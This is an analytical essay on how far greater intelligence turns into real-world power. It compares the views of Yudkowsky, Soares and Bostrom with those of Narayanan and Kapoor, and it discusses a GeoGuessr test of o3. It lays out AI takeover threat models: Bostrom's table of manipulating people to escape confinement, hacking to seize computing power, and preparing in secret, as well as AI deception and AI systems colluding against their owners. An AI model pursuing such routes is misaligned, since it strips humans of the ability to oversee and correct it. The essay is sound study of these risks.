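# Returns to intelligence: how far a cognitive advantage becomes real-world power, and what that implies for when AI transforms the world and how dangerous it is

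## What returns to intelligence are

Returns to intelligence are the extra power or output that a given gain in intelligence brings while other inputs stay fixed. The phrase is modelled on the economic terms "returns to labour" and "returns to capital". The size of these returns is one of the main points of disagreement about artificial intelligence, because people who expect equally intelligent machines can still differ enormously over what those machines will do to the world.

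In 2025, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker who works on AI risk, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, about a panel she had joined the year before at the DealBook conference in New York. It had about ten members, mostly venture capitalists and technologists. When the moderator asked who thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, seven or eight people raised their hands. Cotra did not. A few questions later, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, and she disagreed again. Most of the panel expected human-level AI sooner than she did but expected it to change much less. She thinks there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era.

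Some of that gap came from different uses of the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). When Cotra pressed the panellists, they backed away from the moderator's definition and said things like "we kind of already have AGI". But differences in wording can't explain the whole gap. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, said that forecasts among thoughtful people who have debated the question with one another range from AI adding 0.3 percentage points to yearly economic growth to the economy growing at 1,000% a year or more at its peak. Two people could agree on every test score, and agree that AI will soon out-think any living scientist, but still expect very different effects. One might expect AI to remake laboratories, factories and armies within a few years, and worry about who or what will then be in charge. The other might expect growth of about 2% a year, as in the past century and a half,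 with AI as the latest invention to keep it going.

### Intelligence and power

Intelligence is the ability to find actions that achieve goals across many kinds of problems. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word in nearly this sense in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), to mean a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He adds that researchers still dispute whether it is one ability or several.

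In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) defines intelligence more exactly, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as the chess computer Deep Blue steered the board towards a win while Garry Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. "Cross-domain" means that the ability applies to many kinds of problems. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Efficiency matters because natural selection also produces good designs of many kinds, but needs far more time and computation than an engineer. A system with a lot of intelligence in this sense could do consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions by predicting their outcomes and searching for the ones that lead to a goal.

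Power is the ability to change the world as one wants. It depends on intelligence, but also on resources, access, allies and legal standing. A surgeon who loses access to an operating theatre loses most of her power to heal, even though she is as intelligent as before.

If we define intelligence as the ability to steer the future, then more intelligence means more power by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. Yudkowsky acknowledges a version of this problem. He compares his definition to answering "what do you mean by fire?" with "the release of phlogiston", which assumes a theory of fire. Opponents of his outlook can make the reverse mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. According to Mihail Velikov's summary, they split "superintelligence" into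 capability and power, and attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence. The split is useful, but the point about tools settles less than it seems to, because inventing tools takes intelligence.

### Total and marginal returns

Suppose output is a function *f*(*I*, *R*), where *I* is intelligence and *R* is everything else. The total return to intelligence is the difference between *f*(*I*, *R*) and *f*(0, *R*), the output with the same *R* but no intelligence. The marginal return is what one more unit of *I* adds, with *R* fixed. One can be huge while the other is close to zero.

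Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has ten planes, each of the first ten pilots puts one more plane in the air. The total return to pilots is the entire air force, because no plane flies without them. The marginal return to an eleventh pilot is zero until the air force buys another plane, and then it is one more plane in the air. Planes here are a bottleneck, an input that more of the other input cannot quickly replace. When intelligence is the plentiful input, the bottleneck may be experiment time, machinery, data, consent or law. Forecasts about AI depend mostly on the marginal return to intelligence, and we can't infer what the next increment will add from everything human intelligence has built, from farming to spaceflight, because that is evidence about the total return.

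Marginal returns also differ by field. In Amodei's example, particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but lack the accelerator data to choose among them, so it is unclear that far cleverer physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Gene editing, by contrast, lacked an idea for much of its history, if Amodei has that history right. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realized it could serve as a general editing tool.

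Returns to intelligence also depend on the time period considered. Holding other inputs fixed is reasonable over a month but odd over thirty years, because a clever enough agent might use that time to add to them, for example by building the accelerator.

### Returns against nature and returns against opponents

When the obstacle is nature, as in curing a disease, success depends on the absolute level of skill, because a tumour does not become harder to treat when a rival hospital hires better doctors. In a war, a lawsuit or an election, the other side's ability determines how hard the task is, so only the gap between the two sides' abilities counts.

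Chess ratings make this exact. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score (a win counts 1, a draw ½) of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. The formula uses only the difference between the two players' ratings. Yudkowsky notes that giving an unchanged chess program exponentially more computing power increases how many moves ahead it searches only linearly, and that its rating seems to rise linearly as well. By that measure, the returns to computing power diminish steeply. Yet if each doubling adds roughly the same number of points, a player who doubles alone gains that many points on the opponent from any starting point, while the gap stays the same if both double. Loosely, the same would apply to rival states that obtain equally good AI. Their gains against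 each other would largely cancel, though their gains against disease would still add up.

Most undertakings mix both kinds. Developing a vaccine is a problem in biology, but its makers may also have to beat a competitor to market or win over a public that distrusts them.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. It too is relative. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 and might not be enough today. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) tried to put a size on the lead. Any great power of 1910, he reasoned, could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way, so a lead of about 30 years over those powers would have sufficed for the world. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times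 faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between 3 years and 0.3. (He later found a flaw in this argument, so the numbers are best taken as an illustration.)

These are leads in technology and economic strength, and a lead in intelligence is not yet a lead in either. In a 2014 online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, commenters on Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* disputed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One objected that the team would only have to match a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

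A government or a company that controls the AI might hold such an advantage. Takeover is narrower and means that AI systems themselves gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. It need not involve extinction. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep robust control of the world while still relying on people for key physical work.

### Better, faster and more

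People call a system smarter when it thinks better, thinks faster or has more minds working together. Bostrom calls these quality, speed and collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on his chapter, compares them to baking better cakes, baking a cake faster and baking more cakes. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, just as humans can do things that other animals can't. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but in less time. A collective superintelligence improves by adding members or organising them better, and it does best on work that divides into parts.

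The same notes show how the three differ on a trivial task, finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding minds also adds the burden of communication, which a single fast mind avoids, though a group may benefit from its members' varied knowledge.

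Amodei's "powerful AI" has all three advantages. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. Many arguments about what such a system could do apply to only one of these advantages. If a cell culture takes two weeks to grow, thinking a hundred times faster saves almost no time. A thousand copies might help a good deal if there are enough laboratories to grow a thousand cultures in parallel, but not if each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A better thinker might see which cultures are worth growing and skip the rest. But in a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors compound so quickly that, according to Amodei, even enormously more computing power extends the forecast only slightly.

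People have claimed low returns for each kind separately. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine ability, conjectured in March 2026 that quality has a ceiling. Noahpinion, Noah Smith's economics newsletter, quotes him as calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is round enough. This is a stronger claim than the ordinary one about planes and pilots, because it is about how intelligent anything can be, not just what intelligence can achieve. It does not cover speed or the other advantages of machines.

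Phil Goetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He had not put the research online, so the figures deserve little weight. Goetz blamed the way scientists organise their work and pass on discoveries, while others replied that earlier scientists had simply taken the easier discoveries. If Goetz is right, well-coordinated copies of an AI might avoid the problem, but if the easy discoveries are gone, extra copies face the same harder problems that people do.

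### Building better AI and changing the world

Cognitive reinvestment is the use of intelligence to build more intelligence, for instance when AI systems design better AI systems. How much it increases intelligence is a separate question from how much intelligence achieves in the outside world. AI might improve itself rapidly while running clinical trials and building power stations take as long as ever. AI that cannot improve itself could still double the pace of medicine if it were copied a million times. Amodei thinks that powerful AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect on the world. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and far greater capability or impact. It may be fast or slow, and it may be fast for capability without being fast for impact.

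The arrival of AGI is also distinct from transformative impact. AGI is, broadly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary widely in what they require. OpenAI has defined it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google DeepMind as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Chollet as a system that efficiently picks up skills outside its training data. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who collected these and other definitions in 2026, calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud". Today's systems meet some definitions but not others, which is how serious people could announce in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived while others put it a decade or more away. A timeline, or forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, is therefore of little use until its author specifies the milestone.

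Cotra proposes a clearer milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, with the chips, robots and industry behind them, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026 she thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Reaching it would take more than intelligence, because people or AI systems would have to build the robots first.

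Transformative impact is change in the economy and technology at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, when, Cotra says, growth in the leading economies rose from well below 1% a year to about 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why an invention does not bring such change by itself. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes their work as dividing a technology's progress into three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. AGI would be an invention under this scheme. In Jotwell's example, a company trains a new language model, somebody turns it into a better tool for legal research, and law firms then have to be persuaded to use it.

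### Three positions and two forecasts

The strong view is that even a modest lead in intelligence soon becomes decisive power, because a good enough planner can get whatever else it needs or do without it. The bottleneck view is that any amount of intelligence is limited by the need for inputs that thinking cannot quickly replace, and that AI will spread as electricity and the internet did. The intermediate view is that these limits apply at first, but that intelligence then makes it possible to get around many of them.

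Few people fit neatly at either extreme. Amodei, who holds the middle view, rejects both the view that AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the second view as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully hold it. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* that he agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because he gives more weight than Amodei does to human imperfections and to institutional and legal constraints.

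Where someone stands on this scale affects when they expect AI to transform the world and how likely they think it is to end in takeover. Cotra calls the correlation between the speed-up people expect and how worried they are "very strong". In her sketch, reasonable people who want to accelerate AI think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe think the upheaval could come in five years, one year, or conceivably a week, and would like to stretch that to ten years.

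## The view that a modest cognitive advantage becomes decisive power

Three people have done most to develop the strong view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for it since the 2000s. Nick Bostrom gave it a book-length academic treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and answer further questions in a long online supplement.

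Yudkowsky and Soares list the claims that the book's case for danger rests on in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page of the supplement. Superintelligent machines would pursue ends (chapter 3), those ends would not be what anybody asked for (chapter 4), taking the resources people live on would serve those ends (chapter 5), and the machines could build their own infrastructure and make the world uninhabitable (chapter 6). Only the last claim is about returns to intelligence. Someone who accepted it but rejected the claim in chapter 4 would expect AI to be immensely powerful and perhaps immensely useful.

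None of the three sets out the argument for that link in exactly this form, but it comes to roughly five premises:

1. Agents gain power by choosing good actions.
2. A stronger search finds actions that a weaker mind could not list.
3. A consequentialist planner can chain those actions together, and it treats whatever stands in the way, people included, as a problem to solve.
4. Such a planner can acquire resources from a small start.
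5. Human ability is nowhere near the ceiling, so a machine could be far better at all this than people are.

### Choosing, searching and planning

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards a preferred outcome. Prediction has an objective measure. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability *q*, and we score her log *q* if it rains and log(1 − *q*) if it stays dry. If the true chance of rain is 80%, her average score is

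0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*),

which is highest at *q* = 0.8. She can't gain by exaggerating, and as forecasters with the same information improve, their forecasts converge. Steering doesn't converge, since two equally skilled generals may be fighting on opposite sides. But either general will give better orders if he can better predict their results, and in that sense power comes from choosing good actions.

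Yet *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the most politically powerful people are not the cleverest. Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that all humans have much the same brain, so comparing a professor with a chief executive teaches us little about large differences in intelligence. Charm and leadership also come from the brain, and chimpanzees lack the intelligence to run a company. He gave a similar answer to the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun, which was that people needed intelligence to invent guns.

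That explains how humans gained power over other species better than it explains how one person gains power over another. A judge's power rests on other people's acceptance of her office. A cleverer rival can't use his intelligence to take her job unless something he can do would change their minds. So the premise holds only if effective actions exist and the agent is in a position to take them.

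A stronger search can matter because the best actions may be ones nobody on the weaker side has thought of. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a chimpanzee that climbs a tree and may feel safe from humans, because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. He also gives the sceptics' reply that humans can't build starships but can tell stories about them, so perhaps a smarter being would only build things that people have already imagined. But imagining a technology doesn't seem to be enough to build it or defend against it. A novelist in 1900 could imagine a bomb that destroys a city without any idea of nuclear fission, but someone trying to build the bomb, or to stop it, needs to know about fission.

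"Search" can rely on recognising patterns rather than working through every possibility. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala reviews research on human experts and finds that they recognise what kind of situation they are in and see what to do, while careful comparison of all the options is more typical of novices. He describes a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant didn't know that the house had a basement or that the fire was in it, but he noticed that the room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire and that water was having little effect. A mind with better pattern recognition might notice many more such signs.

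Experts get this ability through practice with feedback, though, and there is little opportunity to practise taking over the world. Sotala notes that in fields with poor feedback, experienced practitioners are often not much better than beginners. The premise therefore holds only if strong actions remain undiscovered and the available data are good enough for a stronger mind to recognise them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable AI would combine actions into plans that achieve its goals despite opposition, much as the chess program Stockfish reaches checkmate whatever a human opponent tries. If the AI needed a power station and the owners refused to hand it over, it might bargain with them, deceive them or build another elsewhere. It could do any of these without being hostile towards them. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise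 expect a superhuman reasoner faced with a slow experiment to look for another way to get the answer.

But long plans are fragile. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, and any failure ruins it, the whole plan succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A planner that can check the result of each step and change course will do much better, and Stockfish does this at every move. The premise requires most mistakes to be recoverable. That is plausible for ordinary business but less so for a secret plan, because one failed theft could put everyone on guard. The premise also requires an AI that pursues goals over long periods, which the book covers in chapter 3.

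### From a small start to every kind of power

Alexander's earlier *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, compares a superintelligence's power over humans to humans' power over lions, then raises a problem with the comparison. Humanity as a whole is dangerous to lions, but a pack of lions will tear apart a single person who has nothing to build with. A single AI on somebody else's computer looks more like that person than like humanity. Alexander answers that the AI, unlike the person, would have all of human civilization to exploit, by persuading people or by using their technology.

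Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for gaining power, and says that a system has the corresponding cognitive superpower if it excels sufficiently at one of them.

| Superpower | Skills | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research into better thinking | Greater intelligence |
| Strategizing | Long-range planning and forecasting | Distant goals, even against intelligent opposition |
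| Social manipulation | Psychological modelling and persuasion | Human helpers, or release from confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Money for hardware, services and influence |

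An AI need not start with all six superpowers. With intelligence amplification it could make itself smarter until it had the other five (Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines whether such gains would compound). Bostrom thinks other starting points would work too. An AI with only the strategizing superpower might arrange to be the system that human programmers choose to improve. An AI that was good at hacking could steal computing power to run more copies of itself, and one that was good at productive work could earn the money to rent it. In Bostrom's main takeover scenario the AI improves itself, then prepares in secret, and acts openly only once it is too strong for anyone to stop.

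Each conversion in such a chain has conditions. Money buys chips only if someone will sell and deliver them, and stolen computing power is useful only until its owner notices. The premise holds only if enough of these conversions succeed before people react, and if the victims lack comparable AI of their own. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists the common objection that if many companies and governments have AI, they might hold one another in check. That could happen only if the AI systems stay loyal to their different owners, and not if they have more in common with one another than with the people who run them.

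Alexander cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, as evidence that someone can start with almost nothing. Nakamoto posted a design to a cryptography forum, kept a store of the currency, and became a multibillionaire on paper when other people adopted it. Nakamoto did turn an idea into a fortune with very little else, but this is one success picked out afterwards from a great many clever proposals on internet forums, most of which earned their authors nothing. The fortune also took years to grow and depended on millions of people wanting the coins.

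Financial markets are another possible route to power. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that anyone who usually knew substantially better than the stock market could make an enormous amount of money very quickly, and that no one does, which implies that almost no one knows much better. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years by being right about one company, Bank of America, so the prize for a better predictor would be large. But the fifth premise is much harder to defend here than it is with lions, because the market pools the knowledge of thousands of capable people and the AI would have to beat all of them.

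### Room above human ability

The personal blog Technically Exists (2018) argues that humans are far below the maximum intelligence that the laws of physics allow. Our ancestors built civilizations soon, by evolutionary standards, after they became able to, so humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence that civilization requires. It would be a strange coincidence if that minimum were also the maximum. Bostrom likewise suggests in *Superintelligence* that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization.

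Alexander also argues from evolutionary timing that steadily improving AI would pass quickly through the range from the village idiot to Einstein. It took roughly fifty million years for the first rat-like creatures to give rise to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. The difference between an average person and Einstein required no further evolution, only ordinary variation, so that range is very narrow when measured in evolutionary time.

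Others think humans are near a limit. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* puts two hard ceilings on natural intelligence, one set by the requirements of stable groups. That ceiling applies to social animals, and there is no obvious reason why it should apply to a machine in a data centre. The same goes for the width of the birth canal, which Alexander suggests may have stopped brains from growing. Some limits on prediction would bind any mind, but as Sotala says, their existence doesn't imply that humans are particularly close to them.

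The claim that better thinking is possible is much more plausible than the claim that it always helps. In noughts and crosses, for example, a bright ten-year-old will draw every game against a perfect player. The premise requires room for improvement in the abilities that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and invention. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that greater intelligence may not always turn directly into greater power and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they see no reason for the plateaus to be close to the human level. That is fair, but it doesn't establish where the plateaus are.

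### Humans and chimpanzees

The argument so far concerns a large lead in intelligence, but its proponents think a smaller one might be enough, based on how humans compare with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. The two species have very similar brains, yet humans decide the future of chimpanzees, who have no say in ours.

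In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee brain mainly in being three or four times larger. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed. Our ancestors' brains also grew gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that at some point a small, continuous change in the brain produced a very large change in what our ancestors could do.

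They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. After *n* generations, one neutron has become *k*^*n* on average. For a thousand generations, that is about 0.00004 if *k* is 0.99 and about 21,000 if *k* is 1.01. A 2% difference in *k* decides whether the reaction dies out or runs away, even though the physics of each collision is the same. If intelligence has thresholds like this, a developer or an AI slightly past one could be far more powerful than a rival slightly short of it.

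AI models have grown by far more than three or four times. GPT-2, released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-3 had 175 billion. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years after GPT-2, is 1.8 trillion, about a thousand times GPT-2's size. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where any threshold lies. The next one might need a model a few times larger or a decade of new science, and there may not be one that matters. They add that their overall argument doesn't depend on thresholds, only on AI continuing to improve at prediction and steering until it surpasses us, quickly or slowly. So even in its best-known defence, the strong view doesn't strictly require a *modest* advantage to be decisive. Thresholds make that a real possibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares use them mainly to argue that waiting is unsafe.

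Yudkowsky also used the comparison in 2017 against François Chollet, who had argued that an intelligence explosion was implausible. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, calls the analogy "pretty compelling" before questioning it. The pattern doesn't hold among other animals, which is one reason for doubt. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than rats, but rats live on nearly every landmass and chimpanzees are endangered. If every increase in intelligence brought more power, we would expect chimpanzees to be close to dominating their forests. If intelligence brings great power only above some threshold, that would explain why they aren't, but it would also mean that even large increases below the threshold can bring very little.

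### Brains or culture

Many anthropologists and psychologists would say that the comparison wrongly attributes human success to individual intelligence. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Joseph Henrich, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. One person improves a tool, others copy it, and someone later improves it again. In a 2023 paper, Henrich describes humans as entirely reliant on acquiring this accumulated knowledge to survive. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, saying that we are "smart because we are cultured, rather than cultured because we are smart," as quoted in OpenEvo's *Cumulative Culture*, a teaching page on human evolution.

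A case from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* illustrates this. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for many generations. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that was a local staple, but they starved because they didn't know how to prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, even though they were as intelligent as anyone else.

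The history of technology supports the objection too. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams says that the pinnacle of chimpanzee culture ten thousand years ago was fishing for termites with twigs, and that it still is. In less time than that, humans went from stone tools to spacecraft. Human brains changed very little in that time, so in the notation *f*(*I*, *R*), almost all of the increase in power came while *I* stayed about the same and *R* grew. By 1969 the builders of the Apollo spacecraft had libraries, factories and several billion contemporaries, all of which equally intelligent people in the Stone Age lacked.

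Defenders of the strong view reply that the capacity for culture is itself cognitive. An LSE article on what makes humans special (2016) gives the example of GPS satellites. No single inventor could have produced one, and building one took years of small improvements to earlier work. But keeping those improvements depends on an ability to copy faithfully, which other animals seem to lack. Chimpanzees have long lived alongside human knowledge without being able to take it up. Sotala cites Bostrom's observation that nonhuman animals can't reach human levels of thought even when "intensely trained by human instructors".

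Henrich would not quite accept this. He thinks natural selection favoured the capacity for culture directly, rather than producing it as a by-product of general intelligence, and that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. If a general increase in reasoning ability made humans powerful, a machine that reasons better than we do might gain power in a similar way, but it might gain nothing comparable if our power came from a particular knack for copying and teaching.

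The reply does show that culture cannot replace brains, because people needed both. Burke and Wills died without the Yandruwandha's knowledge, but chimpanzees could not have used that knowledge even if they had been given it. The comparison therefore still shows that a fairly small change in a brain can make an enormous difference to what its owners eventually achieve, and anyone who thinks cognitive differences are always minor has to explain that result.

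The step from chimpanzee to human doesn't show that the next increase in intelligence will bring as much power. That step produced a species that can accumulate a lot of knowledge from one that can't, and it may be available only once. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of our culture already, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out when they warn that language and science may not act as thresholds for machines. This saves the AI thousands of years of accumulation, but humans have that culture too, so the AI would need some other advantage to open a gap as large as the one between us and chimpanzees. One candidate is that copies of an AI might share what they learn far faster than people can, which would greatly improve the ability that Henrich thinks made us powerful. The time involved also matters, because early humans needed many thousands of years to turn their advantage into dominance,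 and none of the other animals knew what was happening.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

People new to the strong view usually ask how the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly decline to give a specific plan. Their book follows a fictional AI, Sable, through a takeover, but they offer the story as an illustration of how one might go.

Their reason is that we can often predict who will win without predicting how. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky uses the example of Garry Kasparov playing a novice. An onlooker who barely knows the rules can predict that Kasparov will win, because it is enough to know what he is trying to do and how good he is at it. To predict his every move, the onlooker would have to be as good at chess as Kasparov. By the same reasoning, a person who could specify a superintelligence's best plan would have to be as good a planner as the superintelligence,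 so any plan an author can think of is probably worse than the one the AI would use.

Critics complain that this protects the claim from all evidence. If a critic shows that a proposed takeover plan wouldn't work, a defender can answer that the AI would find a different one. If the critic can't think of a plan that would work, the defender can say that chimpanzees couldn't think of helicopters either. Alexander, for example, suggests that a superintelligence might discover a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotizes anyone who hears it. He admits that the idea sounds silly to him but says that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions, an argument that could defend almost any power. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of the book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists their critique among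 the main responses.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are hard. A physicist can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot tea without tracking its molecules. On this view, the claim is quite definite because it is a prediction about which side loses.

The logic of this answer is sound, because we can scientifically predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. But the prediction about Kasparov rests on knowledge that we lack about AI. We know that he wants to win, how he has done against other players, and that the starting position gives him a fair chance. The position matters because even Stockfish can't win with only its king. A superintelligence would have no record of contests against a civilization, and people disagree about whether it would start from a winnable position. Saying that the stronger player wins doesn't settle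 this disagreement, because the bottleneck view holds that beyond some point, skill in such a contest no longer decides the result.

The premises are easier to test than the conclusion. Researchers could check whether more capable AI systems find strategies that experts had missed, carry out longer plans, or acquire more money and access from the same small starting resources. If systems became much better at reasoning but no better at these things, that would be evidence against the strong view. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that a threshold might still lie ahead. They could be right, but a neutral observer would have some reason to doubt them more each time they had to give that reply.

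### Locating photographs from scant clues

Alexander ran a small test of this kind in 2025, based on GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Google Street View image was taken. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, had reported that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, could name the exact beach in Monterey, California, from a photograph that showed little besides sand, surf and grey sky. Alexander used her long prompt with harder pictures. The first was from Street View, and the others were old photographs of his own that had never been online. He took screenshots and re-saved them to remove any hidden location data, and flipped the images left to right to make them harder to match with Street View.

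| Photograph | True location | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, with a specific guess about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | A few miles north of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
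| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong as fourth guess |
| A house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander wrote that for the first time he felt like the chimpanzee staring at the helicopter. He had wrongly assumed that the photograph of rocks contained too little information for anyone to tell where it was taken. His mistake is the best evidence in the episode for the strong view, since it suggests that a problem may seem impossible to us only because we can't see how to solve it.

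But o3 got only two of the six right, and it did worse on an ordinary house than on an empty plain. When Alexander told it in a new conversation that the river photograph dated from 2008, it put the Mekong first but picked a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one. He also found its explanations unsatisfying, because it seemed to settle on the right plain before it had enough evidence.

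The size of o3's advantage also depends on whom it is compared with. Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, played five rounds against o3. According to Simon Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 guessed better in only two rounds, but by enough to win narrowly on total score. That would put it near the top of the human range rather than far above it. Alexander doubted this, since Patterson had not used Piper's prompt and many of his pictures were easy enough for an untrained person to do well on. Some Astral Codex Ten readers also disputed the helicopter comparison, citing Trevor Rainbolt, who is famous for his skill at GeoGuessr, as a counterexample. If a person can already do something very similar, the surprise at o3's performance came partly from not knowing how good people can get.

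Alexander ended up somewhat reassured, because o3 seemed to rely on clues that humans can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky, and it failed when there were too few of them. He also wondered whether any feat starts to look ordinary once it has happened. Identifying the beach was a feat of inference, but it gave o3 no money, allies or access, and an AI would still have to find a way to turn such knowledge into them.

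## The view that other inputs limit what intelligence can do

People who hold the bottleneck view mostly accept that AI will keep improving, and some expect it to outdo humans at many tasks. But they doubt it could quickly get the machinery, permission and cooperation that power also requires.

### Power through tools and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known version of the case. They argue that the important thing to measure is power, not intelligence. They object to ranking species by intelligence on a single scale, with AI moving past humans, because intelligence isn't well defined across species and can't be measured on one scale. Modern humans differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and technology. In that sense, Narayanan and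 Kapoor write, we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

Henrich makes a similar point about culture, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it to draw a conclusion about control. They describe the usual worry as having two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to humans losing control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They say people who fear superintelligence doubt that the first step can be blocked, so those people rely on alignment, which means making sure that a powerful system doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step, and they suggest borrowing methods from other kinds of engineering. One example is the cybersecurity rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. An AI that schedules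 a hospital's operations would need to know which surgeons are free, but it wouldn't need access to the hospital's bank account. In the notation *f*(*I*, *R*), *I* can grow while people decide how much of *R* the AI gets.

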